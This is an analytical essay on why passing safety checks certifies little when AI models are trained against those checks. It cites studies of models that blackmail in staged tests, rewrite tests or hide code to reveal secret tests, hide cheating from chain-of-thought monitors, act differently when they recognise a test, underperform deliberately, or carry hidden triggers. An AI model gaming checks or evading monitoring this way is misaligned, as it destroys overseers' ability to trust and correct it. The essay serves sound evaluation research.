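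## What happens when a model is trained until it passes

Developers usually test a model many times before they release it, and they use the failures to decide what to train next. This is reasonable, because it lets them fix known faults before release, but it also means the tests help shape the model they are meant to evaluate.

When a factory part fails a go/no-go gauge check, somebody looks for the cause. Suppose a drill has worn down and now makes holes that are too narrow. An engineer replaces the drill, perhaps schedules the next replacement, and the inspector checks the new parts with the same gauge. The repair itself doesn't use the gauge. The new drill makes wider holes because it is wider, and it would do so even if the factory had no gauge.

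Repairs to AI models often work differently. Suppose a developer checks a model and finds that it will blackmail an engineer in a staged scenario. The developer produces many similar scenarios and trains the model on good responses to them, or rewards responses that a grader rates highly. This can raise the score without anyone finding out why the model chose blackmail. The developer then repeats the check and trains the model further if it still fails. Some developers instead train several versions and keep the one that scores best.

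Volkswagen built its cars to pass a particular test, and AI developers sometimes make factory-style repairs, so the contrast isn't simply between metal and software. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all its training tasks. The team fixed the bugs that made them possible, and the cheating rate fell sharply. Shingo would probably have approved of this fix, but it isn't evidence of what the model would do if it found another bug.

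### A hundred flawed versions

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 versions of a model, all with the same flaw, and a check that catches it in every one. The developer retrains them all against this check. The training removes the flaw in 60 versions. In another 30, it teaches the model only to pass the check, perhaps by behaving well in situations that resemble it. The remaining 10 still fail.

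The developer now sees 90 versions pass, and a third of them are flawed. Repeating the check doesn't help, because the 60 repaired versions and the 30 flawed ones all respond correctly. The same check used to catch every flawed version and now catches only 10 out of 40.

Suppose the developer also has a check that it has kept out of training (a held-out check), which looks for the same flaw in quite different situations. It catches 24 of the 30 flawed versions and raises no false alarms. Discarding those 24 leaves 66 versions, only 6 of them flawed.

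Discarding models is expensive, so the developer may prefer to train the 24 against the held-out check as well. Suppose this works about as well as the first round, repairing 14, teaching 8 to pass both checks without being repaired, and leaving 2 failing.

| What the developer has done | Versions that pass | Flawed versions among them | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained against the first check | 90 | 30 | 33% |
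| Then discarded the 24 that failed the held-out check | 66 | 6 | 9% |
| Or retrained those 24 against the held-out check | 88 | 14 | 16% |

The extra training raised the number of sound versions from 60 to 74. But a version that passes is more likely to be flawed than if the developer had discarded the failures, and neither check can find the 14 flawed versions that still pass. If the second round had repaired only 4 versions and taught 18 to pass while still flawed, the developer would have seen the same 88 passes, but 24 of them would have been flawed.

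The held-out check also has to differ enough from the first one. If the two were very similar, the held-out check might catch only 3 of the 30 flawed versions. That would leave 27 among 87 passes, which is hardly better than having no second check.

### Goodhart's law

The 30 versions that only learned to pass are an instance of Goodhart's law, which people usually quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. For an AI developer, the goal is good behaviour in use and the measure is the score on a check.

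Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. In the simplest model, a version's score is its true quality plus a random error, so a version with a very high score has probably been lucky as well as good. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

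variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If quality and error have equal variances, a version that scores 10 points above average has an expected quality only 5 points above average. Any developer who keeps the best-scoring version faces this problem, but one who knows the size of the error can correct for it. Errors with a different distribution can do much more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers.

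Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure beyond the range where it was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Similarly, a monitor that works well on a model's ordinary reasoning may fail on the unusual reasoning the model produces after long training against that monitor.

In causal Goodhart, trying to raise a score breaks its link with the goal. If a teacher coaches pupils in exam technique, their marks go up but become a poorer guide to what else they can do. Training a model on near-copies of a check is very similar, and this variant fits the 30 versions best. Causal Goodhart doesn't require the model to have any aim of its own.

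Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent's aims. Strategic passing would be an example, though there is little evidence of it in current models. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Models certainly do something similar when they rewrite tests to earn their reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, but warned that this could change. It seems to have changed, since GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal METR's secret tests.

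### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research ran a large experiment of this kind on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. As a stand-in for scheming, they measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting.

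Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 situations that different researchers had built separately from the training material, so the result is much more impressive than a good score on near-copies of the training tasks. However, rare but serious failures remained, and the training had a proportionally smaller effect on a test of typical ChatGPT conversations, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why the effect was smaller.

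One possible reason is that the training also made the models more aware of being tested. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such remarks. OpenAI concluded that greater awareness could explain some of the fall in covert actions, but did not estimate how much. The improvement in real use could therefore be much smaller than thirtyfold, though nothing in the experiment suggests that it was zero.

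In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced some of this awareness back to o3's earlier training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task. During training meant only to make the model more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it remarked on being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. A developer can therefore make its alignment checks less reliable without training on them.

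They then compared this early model with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders, and OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which. In a test of deliberate underperformance, however, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

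### Penalising what a model writes

Models often state plainly in their chain of thought that they are about to cheat. In the other well-known experiment from 2025, OpenAI used a monitor to penalise such reasoning while training a model on coding tasks. The model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cases because the reasoning no longer revealed them, just as factory workers would report fewer faults if they were fined for each report.

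The monitor in this part of the experiment read only the model's reasoning. A monitor that also read the finished code would presumably have caught some of the cheating. Even so, the developer had gained a partial improvement but lost a very useful source of evidence. OpenAI advised others against putting strong pressure on written reasoning.

Later work supports that advice. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, October 2026) reports that models trained in the same way could have the same near-zero score on the check used in training while their cheating ranged from fairly low to nearly constant. Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it informative, though. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that faulty rewards can also make the reasoning less informative, and lists other possible causes,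 including graders that see the reasoning by accident.

### Keeping a check out of training

Many researchers respond to these problems by keeping some checks out of training, as is standard elsewhere in machine learning. Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people show why this is useful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to its blackmail tests and trained models on examples of an assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave. This reduced misconduct in the tests, but not in a separate set of automated audits that Anthropic had kept out of training.

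Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Seeing so many of these scenarios in training may also help explain why both models so often remarked that the extreme ones were tests.

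A held-out check can also be a familiar test with a small change. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 further examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers like code, about 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without the formatting.

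That is a small remainder, and most of the repair seems to have been real. A different remedy did much worse. The researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations from the start, so that it made up only a fifth of the training data. GPT-4o again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so on those questions the two remedies looked about equally good. With the code formatting, however, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned.

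A held-out check becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions of a model, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help through luck. The chance that at least one appears to help is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer who keeps whichever version does best on the check will gradually come to overrate its models. Training on the check is worse, because it can turn a flawed version that fails into a flawed version that passes, while selection can only choose among versions that already exist.

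A stricter policy would use a held-out check only to reject models, but few companies are likely to throw away an expensive model if they think they can fix it. They can look for the cause of the failure, as a factory would, or train on quite different material and see whether the held-out result improves. Training directly on a failure is also sometimes fine. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for bypassing a model's safeguards, because the test then covers most of what the developer cares about. They object to it when the failure is blackmail, which they regard as a symptom of a broader problem.

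### Teaching reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success when their training material explained why an action was right. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave. The misconduct rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used transcripts in which the assistant again behaved well but also discussed its values and reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%.

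They had more success with training material that looked nothing like the tests. In this set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. Training on it reduced misconduct to about 1%, matching the result from a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did best in a broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, the rate was 19%.

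This is good evidence that the training changed more than the response to one test. The advice may instead have taught the model to recognise moral tests of all kinds, but that would not easily explain why the rewriting step made such a difference. In another experiment, Anthropic first taught models different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then trained them on identical examples of those preferences. The models then expressed different values on unrelated subjects such as art and transport, in line with the reasons they had learned.

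Other attempts have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment from March 2026 in which one model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both then received the same reasoning training. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the two showed no consistent difference on more realistic tests involving conversation and tool use.

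The two companies' results don't flatly contradict each other, because their methods differed. Anthropic used material that explained a particular character in detail, then trained the model in good conduct. OpenAI used another group's collection of scenarios and deliberately left out safety training, and it remains hopeful about other versions of the method. But a developer can't assume that stories meant to teach good behaviour will improve a model's conduct, and they may offer little protection against faults in later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on such documents did not prevent the broader misalignment that can develop when a model learns to cheat for reward. Kutasov and colleagues had not claimed that their methods would prevent models from learning to cheat.

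### Repairs that carried over

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides the broadest evidence that repairs can generalise. The researchers had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. A separate program scored the model, so the agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents entirely.

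The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then chose whichever leading method did best on that benchmark and tried it on models up to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted. They acknowledged that the hidden benchmark was no longer fully independent once they had used it to choose a method, so they relied on open-ended audits, which had played no part in the selection, as the final test. Models treated with the chosen methods also did better than untreated models in almost every audit comparison.

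When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Causal Goodhart would predict this, because there are many ways to raise one score without removing the underlying fault, but fewer ways to raise several dissimilar scores together. Developers who have to train against checks can therefore reduce the danger by using varied ones, as long as they still keep some out of training.

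The main experiments used small models, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. A repair that generalises from one test of deception to another may do nothing about a failure that nobody has thought to test for. After making progress on blackmail, Anthropic published a study of a wider range of simulated workplaces, in which frontier models misbehaved in other ways, such as altering records or hiding a code change.

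## What a passed check can certify

A pass can mislead when developers retrain the model until it passes. Even when nobody has trained the model on the check, a pass certifies less than people tend to assume. The limits are easiest to see for a model that behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose such a model gets through 3,000 test runs without a failure. If it fails in a share *p* of all runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who has seen *n* clean runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, which is 1 in 1,000 for this model. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons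 when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct could still have a long-run rate as high as about 1 in 33.

For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 runs are too few to show it. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the tester would need three million clean runs.

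*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication of failure rate by number of uses, and notes that it assumes independent runs under fixed conditions. Independence is easy to lose, as when the 9,000 replies collected from each model came from only 90 prompts. If every reply had been clean, the rule of three would have put the failure rate on those 90 prompts below about 0.03%. For other prompts, the effective sample size is closer to 90 than to 9,000, so the limit would be about 3%, assuming the 90 were a random sample of what people ask.

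A clean record is also harder to interpret when the feared outcome takes several steps. For example, an agent might have to pass four milestones to set up its own computing infrastructure. Complete successes are rare, so testers often start the agent at each milestone in turn and see whether it gets past. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. It calculates how many tries the agent can have in deployment while the tester remains 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the whole task is below 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

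### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that a computer meets the requirement would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

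In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy of the system running continuously would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

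Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after *t* hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that the system will run another *s* hours without failing is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000. The chance that it will last another billion hours is about one in a million.

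An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, perhaps because the same team has built good systems before. But then the observer's final confidence comes mostly from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test begins. Repairing faults doesn't easily justify such confidence either. Engineers find the common faults first, and in one set of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to rule that out was another long run without failures.

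Language models seem to have an advantage here. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. For example, if a system receives one input a day but each input takes only a tenth of a second to test, their million years shrink to 1.3 years. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once without waiting for customers, so testing a billion short exchanges would be expensive but not absurd. Long tasks would be harder to repeat that many times, since some of AISI's hacking runs used a million tokens each.

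*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looked back after twenty years and found that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then became more important. The oracle decides whether each output is right, and for AI models it is usually a grader. If the grader wrongly flags one good run in 10,000, a billion good runs will produce about 100,000 false alarms for someone to sort through. If it can't recognise some kind of failure, a billion runs won't reveal that kind any better than ten would.

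A tester can also try to extrapolate to failure rates too low to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures failures in conditions where they are more common and projects the trend to conditions where they are rare. In one case a direct count was possible for comparison, and it gave 8 failures in 100,000 runs. The uncertainty grows the further the trend is projected, and the published error bands don't account for the possibility that the trend curves.

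### Passing on purpose

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models can often recognise a test, so a tester also has to allow for the possibility that a model behaved well in order to pass. After a pass, the tester should update using Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each kind of model by the chance that such a model passes, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

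Suppose a tester thinks a model has an 80% chance of being aligned, a 10% chance of being openly flawed and a 10% chance of being strategic. An aligned model passes the check 99% of the time, because even a good model occasionally makes a mistake. An openly flawed model passes 20% of the time. A strategic model detects the check and always passes. Out of 1,000 models in these proportions, 912 pass: 792 aligned, 20 openly flawed and 100 strategic. The table gives the tester's probabilities after this pass and after some further passes.

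| Evidence so far | Aligned | Openly flawed | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| One pass | 86.8% | 2.2% | 11.0% |
| Two passes | 88.3% | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| Ten passes | 87.9% | Below 0.1% | 12.1% |
| One pass, then one on a disguised check | 93.6% | 0.5% | 6.0% |

The first pass is useful because it cuts the chance of a bad model from 20% to about 13%. But the whole improvement comes from filtering out openly flawed models. The chance that the model is strategic rises slightly, mostly because so many openly flawed models fail that strategic ones make up a larger share of those that pass.

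Repeating the check makes this worse. Each pass multiplies the odds that a model is strategic rather than aligned by the ratio of their pass rates, which is 1.00 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. By the tenth pass, almost no models with open flaws remain in the table, and the aligned share has started to fall because some aligned models would have failed a check by mistake. Requiring a perfect record over hundreds of runs would select for models that never make an honest mistake on a test.

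A further check helps only if strategic models sometimes fail it. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical check that looks so much like ordinary work that a strategic model misbehaves half the time, while the other pass rates stay the same. A single pass on this check does more to rule out a strategic model than any number of passes on the original. Repeating the check may add little unless the tester uses a new scenario, because a model that saw through the first one will probably do so again.

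The 10% starting estimate for strategic models is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. There is little evidence of strategic passing in current models, so a tester might reasonably start much lower. If the tester starts at 0.1%, one pass raises the estimate to 0.11%. In both cases the test barely changes the estimate, so any confidence that the model isn't strategic has to come from other evidence.

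The tester would have learned much more from a failure. Of the 1,000 models, 88 fail, and 80 of those are openly flawed. One failed check therefore raises the probability of an open flaw from 10% to about 91%.

### Triggers that tests rarely meet

A model may behave better in tests without recognising them or deceiving anyone, simply because it misbehaves in situations that testers rarely include. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A buyer in a snowy region meets these barely tested conditions on nearly every trip.

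Srivastava calculates how wrong a tester can be in such a case. A trigger is an input that sets off the bad behaviour. A random input is a trigger with probability ε in testing and with a larger probability δ in deployment. The loss gap *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much more harm the model does on average on triggers than on other inputs. Suppose two models, one safe and one unsafe, behave identically except on triggers. The tester runs one of them on *m* random tests and has to estimate how much harm it will do in deployment.

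The chance that none of the tests contains a trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the two models produce the same record, and the tester can't tell which one it came from. Yet the harm they will do in deployment differs by δ*L*. An estimate that is right for one model is wrong by δ*L* for the other, and the best compromise is halfway between, which is wrong by δ*L*/2 for both. One step in Srivastava's proof discards part of this error, so the guaranteed minimum is half as large. For any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

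(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs but one in five inputs in deployment, and each trigger does the maximum harm. Then ε is 0.00001, δ is 0.2 and *L* is 1. After 10,000 tests, the probability that no trigger has appeared is still about 0.905, so the minimum expected error is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. If the safe model causes no loss in deployment, the unsafe one would cause an average loss of at least 0.2, so an error of this size matters.

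More tests do help here, if the tester can run enough of them. By the rule of three, the chance of meeting at least one trigger reaches 95% after about 3/ε tests, which is 300,000 in this example.

The example also suggests a remedy, which is to release the model to a few people first and watch closely. A trigger that comes up in one use in five has only about a 1% chance of not appearing in the first 20 uses, so the developer would learn more from those uses than from the 10,000 tests. This works only if somebody recognises the first failure and it does limited damage. A model that waits for access to something valuable would meet neither condition.

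Srivastava's second result covers testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier replies, instead of picking inputs at random. If the triggers are scattered without any pattern, this approach is no better than random choice. But triggers scattered like that are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, and with the same figures the minimum error falls to about 0.000002. To make triggers that are common in deployment but that such testers can't find, Srivastava uses cryptography. The deployment environment holds a secret key and uses it to build inputs that nobody without the key could feasibly construct. This could describe sabotage by someone who wants a hidden switch in a model. It fits an accidental flaw much less well, because such a flaw would probably have a pattern that testers could look for.

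Srivastava also considers a probe that reads the model's internals and reports whether a trigger has activated the bad behaviour. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it flags, plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. To estimate the harm in deployment to within an error *e*, with a chance η of missing that target, the stated requirement is

(18 ÷ (γ²*e*²)) × ln(12/η)

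samples from deployment, and as many from testing. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has a γ of 0.8. For an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives about 62,000 samples of each. The rarity of triggers in testing doesn't appear in it, which is why Srivastava presents probes as a way past the limit.

The proof's assumptions make its result much less reassuring. Somebody must already know how accurate the probe is, which requires labelled examples of behaviour nobody has found yet. The model must have just two internal states, triggered or not. The tester also needs samples from deployment, but a tester who had those and could score the results could run the model on them directly. By the inequality Srivastava uses, about 740 runs would give the same accuracy without a probe. The proof also seems to have a gap, because it estimates the harm done by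 triggers from the test samples. If one in 100,000 of these is a trigger, 62,000 samples will contain fewer than one trigger on average.

A probe can also miss a misaligned model that has no internal conflict to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) distinguishes a model whose real aim conflicts with its stated one from a "fanatic" that fully endorses a bad aim. The conflict leaves a sign in the first model's internals, which a probe can look for, but the fanatic has no such conflict. An ordinary behavioural check has a better chance of catching the fanatic, because a fanatic has less reason to hide.

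### Two models with one record

Srivastava's tester may run out of tests before finding a trigger. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks the more basic question of whether there could be a flaw that a given set of tests would never reveal, however often someone repeated them.

The theorem assumes that the tester observes the model in only a finite set of situations and that the model can base its behaviour on cues correlated with being tested. It also assumes that two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some other situation. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test covering only the tested situations can tell the two models apart.

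The proof starts with the test record, which consists of the tester's moves and the model's replies. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of each move and each reply, averaged over the cues the model might pick up. The moves have the same probabilities for both models because the tester follows the same procedure, and the replies do too, by the third assumption. Each possible record is therefore equally likely under either model, so no rule for reading records can tell the models apart better than guessing.

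Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions, since tests can't distinguish two models that behave identically in every tested situation. The proof doesn't require the model to react to tests, so it also applies to two pocket calculators that agree on every sum a tester tries but disagree on one the tester doesn't try. People trust calculators anyway because they know how the circuits add and have good reason to expect untested sums to follow the same rules. Nobody yet has a comparable reason to trust language models in untested situations, and passing the same tests more times doesn't provide one.

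A second result in the paper is more informative. It limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in use, according to how much the test gives itself away. Let *R* stand for whether the model is in a test or in use, each equally likely, and *Z* for everything the model can observe. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much *Z* reveals about *R*. It is zero if tests and real use look exactly alike. A model can react to *R* only through *Z*, so its actions can't carry more information about *R* than *Z* does. From this Santos-Grueiro derives

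*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Z*; *R*)),

where *V* is the largest possible difference between the probability of some action in tests and its probability in use.

Suppose the best possible guesser, seeing what the model sees, would correctly identify 60% of tests and 60% of real uses. The cues then carry about 0.02 units of information (measured with natural logarithms), and *V* is at most about 0.2. A model that misbehaves in 1% of tests could therefore misbehave in at most about 21% of real uses. If the cues fully reveal whether the model is being tested, the formula allows a difference of more than 100 percentage points, so it puts no limit on misbehavior in real use.

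This argument for realistic tests is sound but demanding. It guarantees that the misbehaviour rate is at most one in 10,000 higher in use than in tests only if the best possible guesser is right about which is which no more than 50.005% of the time. That accuracy is also hard to measure. A tester can ask today's models to spot the test, as AISI did, but their success rate is only a lower limit on the best guesser's. *Z* also includes the task itself, and a staged emergency differs from an ordinary day's work in ways that no disguise can remove.

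Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in every test layout but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, and another takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the dangerous one 0.008%, so the dangerous agent looked marginally better. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

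To show that a real language model can do the same kind of thing, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on roughly 1,500 examples to give one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being tested and another when told that it was deployed. On new requests with the same wording about testing or deployment, it chose the intended label every time. A tester who always used the test wording would have seen only the first label.

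When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In about two thirds of cases it gave no valid label, and almost all the valid ones were the test label, even when the instructions described deployment. Santos-Grueiro reasonably takes this as further evidence that results depend on how a test is worded. It also suggests that the model had learned to react to a phrase rather than to the idea of being tested. The experiment shows that someone can easily build a model with two modes on purpose, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces one.

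In a follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tried to train the two modes away by penalising a model whenever a probe could read from its internals which setting it was in. This reduced three kinds of deliberately built misbehaviour without measurably reducing the model's usefulness. One of them, writing insecure code after a trigger, stopped even though probes could still read the setting. In some replications, stronger training made the misbehaviour fade and then return. Santos-Grueiro concludes that such training makes two-mode behaviour harder to sustain but can't guarantee its removal. Like any training against a check, it also makes the probe less useful for inspection.

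Both limit papers therefore show what is possible but not how likely it is. Srivastava writes that the worst-case models in the proofs don't imply that typical trained models behave this way, and Santos-Grueiro denies claiming that a model which complies in tests is deceptive. In the Bayesian example, the two papers explain how a bad model can have a pass rate of 1.00, but they don't help a developer choose the prior probability of a bad model. To choose it, the developer has to look at how training shapes models, what earlier models did after passing similar tests, and what tools for reading model internals reveal.

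### What a pass establishes

A pass on a test of ability is the firmest result, provided the model didn't cheat. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general reason why a failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. A model can always hide its ability to tell two inputs apart, but it can't fake that ability if it lacks it. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish but never a maximum, because no behavioural test will reveal a strong model that exactly copies a weaker one.

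When developers test a model for dangerous abilities, they hope it will do badly. But a model that fails to design a weapon may be unable to, or may be holding back. Mahran argues that a safety case resting on behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperated. Trying harder to draw out the ability can help if the model is hiding it clumsily, but not if it is hiding it perfectly.

Passing a behavioural test is good evidence that a model doesn't have open and careless flaws of the kind the test covers. The example's drop from 10% to 2.2% is typical of a decent check, and most of the faults developers find are probably open and careless ones. If the tasks resemble real ones and the test includes enough independent runs, a series of passes also puts an upper limit on how often the model fails at those tasks. That limit applies only to the version tested and to failures the grader can recognise.

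Extending the limit to deployment requires what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. They assume that their agent's chance of success at each milestone is never higher in use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and they state that the test does not check this. Shingo never had to write down such an assumption, because a spring stays in its switch after the switch leaves the factory. An accurate certificate for an AI model would have to include the assumption. For example, it could state that the grader found no unauthorised deletions in 3,000 independent runs of this version on tasks like these, so the rate is probably below 0.1%, if the grader misses almost nothing and the model behaves no worse when the work is real.

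## Where error-proofing still helps: mistakes by the people who build and test models

A certificate like this also depends on people loading the right version of the model, connecting the grader properly and cutting the test machine off from the internet. If they load last week's version by mistake, the 3,000 clean runs will come from a different model than the one being certified.

The best defence of error-proofing for AI starts with the people who build and test models. Shingo's dish helped the worker who assembled the switch. Much like that worker, an engineer who sets up a test wants to do the job properly but sometimes forgets a step. A cunning model doesn't make the engineer more forgetful, so a device that guards against forgetting should work about as well in an AI company as in a factory.

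In 2023, Koessler and Schuett saw no routine work at AI companies that was risky enough to need error-proofing devices, but these companies now do far more routine work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them.

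### Questions about the process and questions about the model

A form for approving a new model might have one checkbox for "The test machine was offline" and another for "The model is honest". Someone can usually check the claim about the process in minutes, but months of testing may not settle the claim about the model.

The table sorts ten sample items by the four conditions that made the dish work. "Partly" means a condition holds for only some of the mistakes the item should catch.

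| Item | Failure known in advance | Clear right answer | No reaction to the check | Pass holds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version tested is the one for release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The grader cannot see the chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The task has a solution within its rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The training data contain no test scenarios | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
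| A person has reviewed every flagged training task | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The prompt lists everything that is off limits | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| The test machine cannot reach the internet | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The monitor catches cheating | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The model does not recognise the test | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model is honest | Partly | No | No | No |

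The top three items are much like Shingo's springs. To confirm the version, for example, a program can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the model's file changes, and compare it with the release file's checksum. A pass on these items remains valid until someone alters the model, the code or the task, and software can detect those changes too.

Keeping test scenarios out of the training data is a little harder. Developers put a canary string, an unusual run of characters, into their test files so that a program can find and remove copies. But a paraphrase of a scenario won't contain the string, and someone has to judge whether a training task is too similar to a test.

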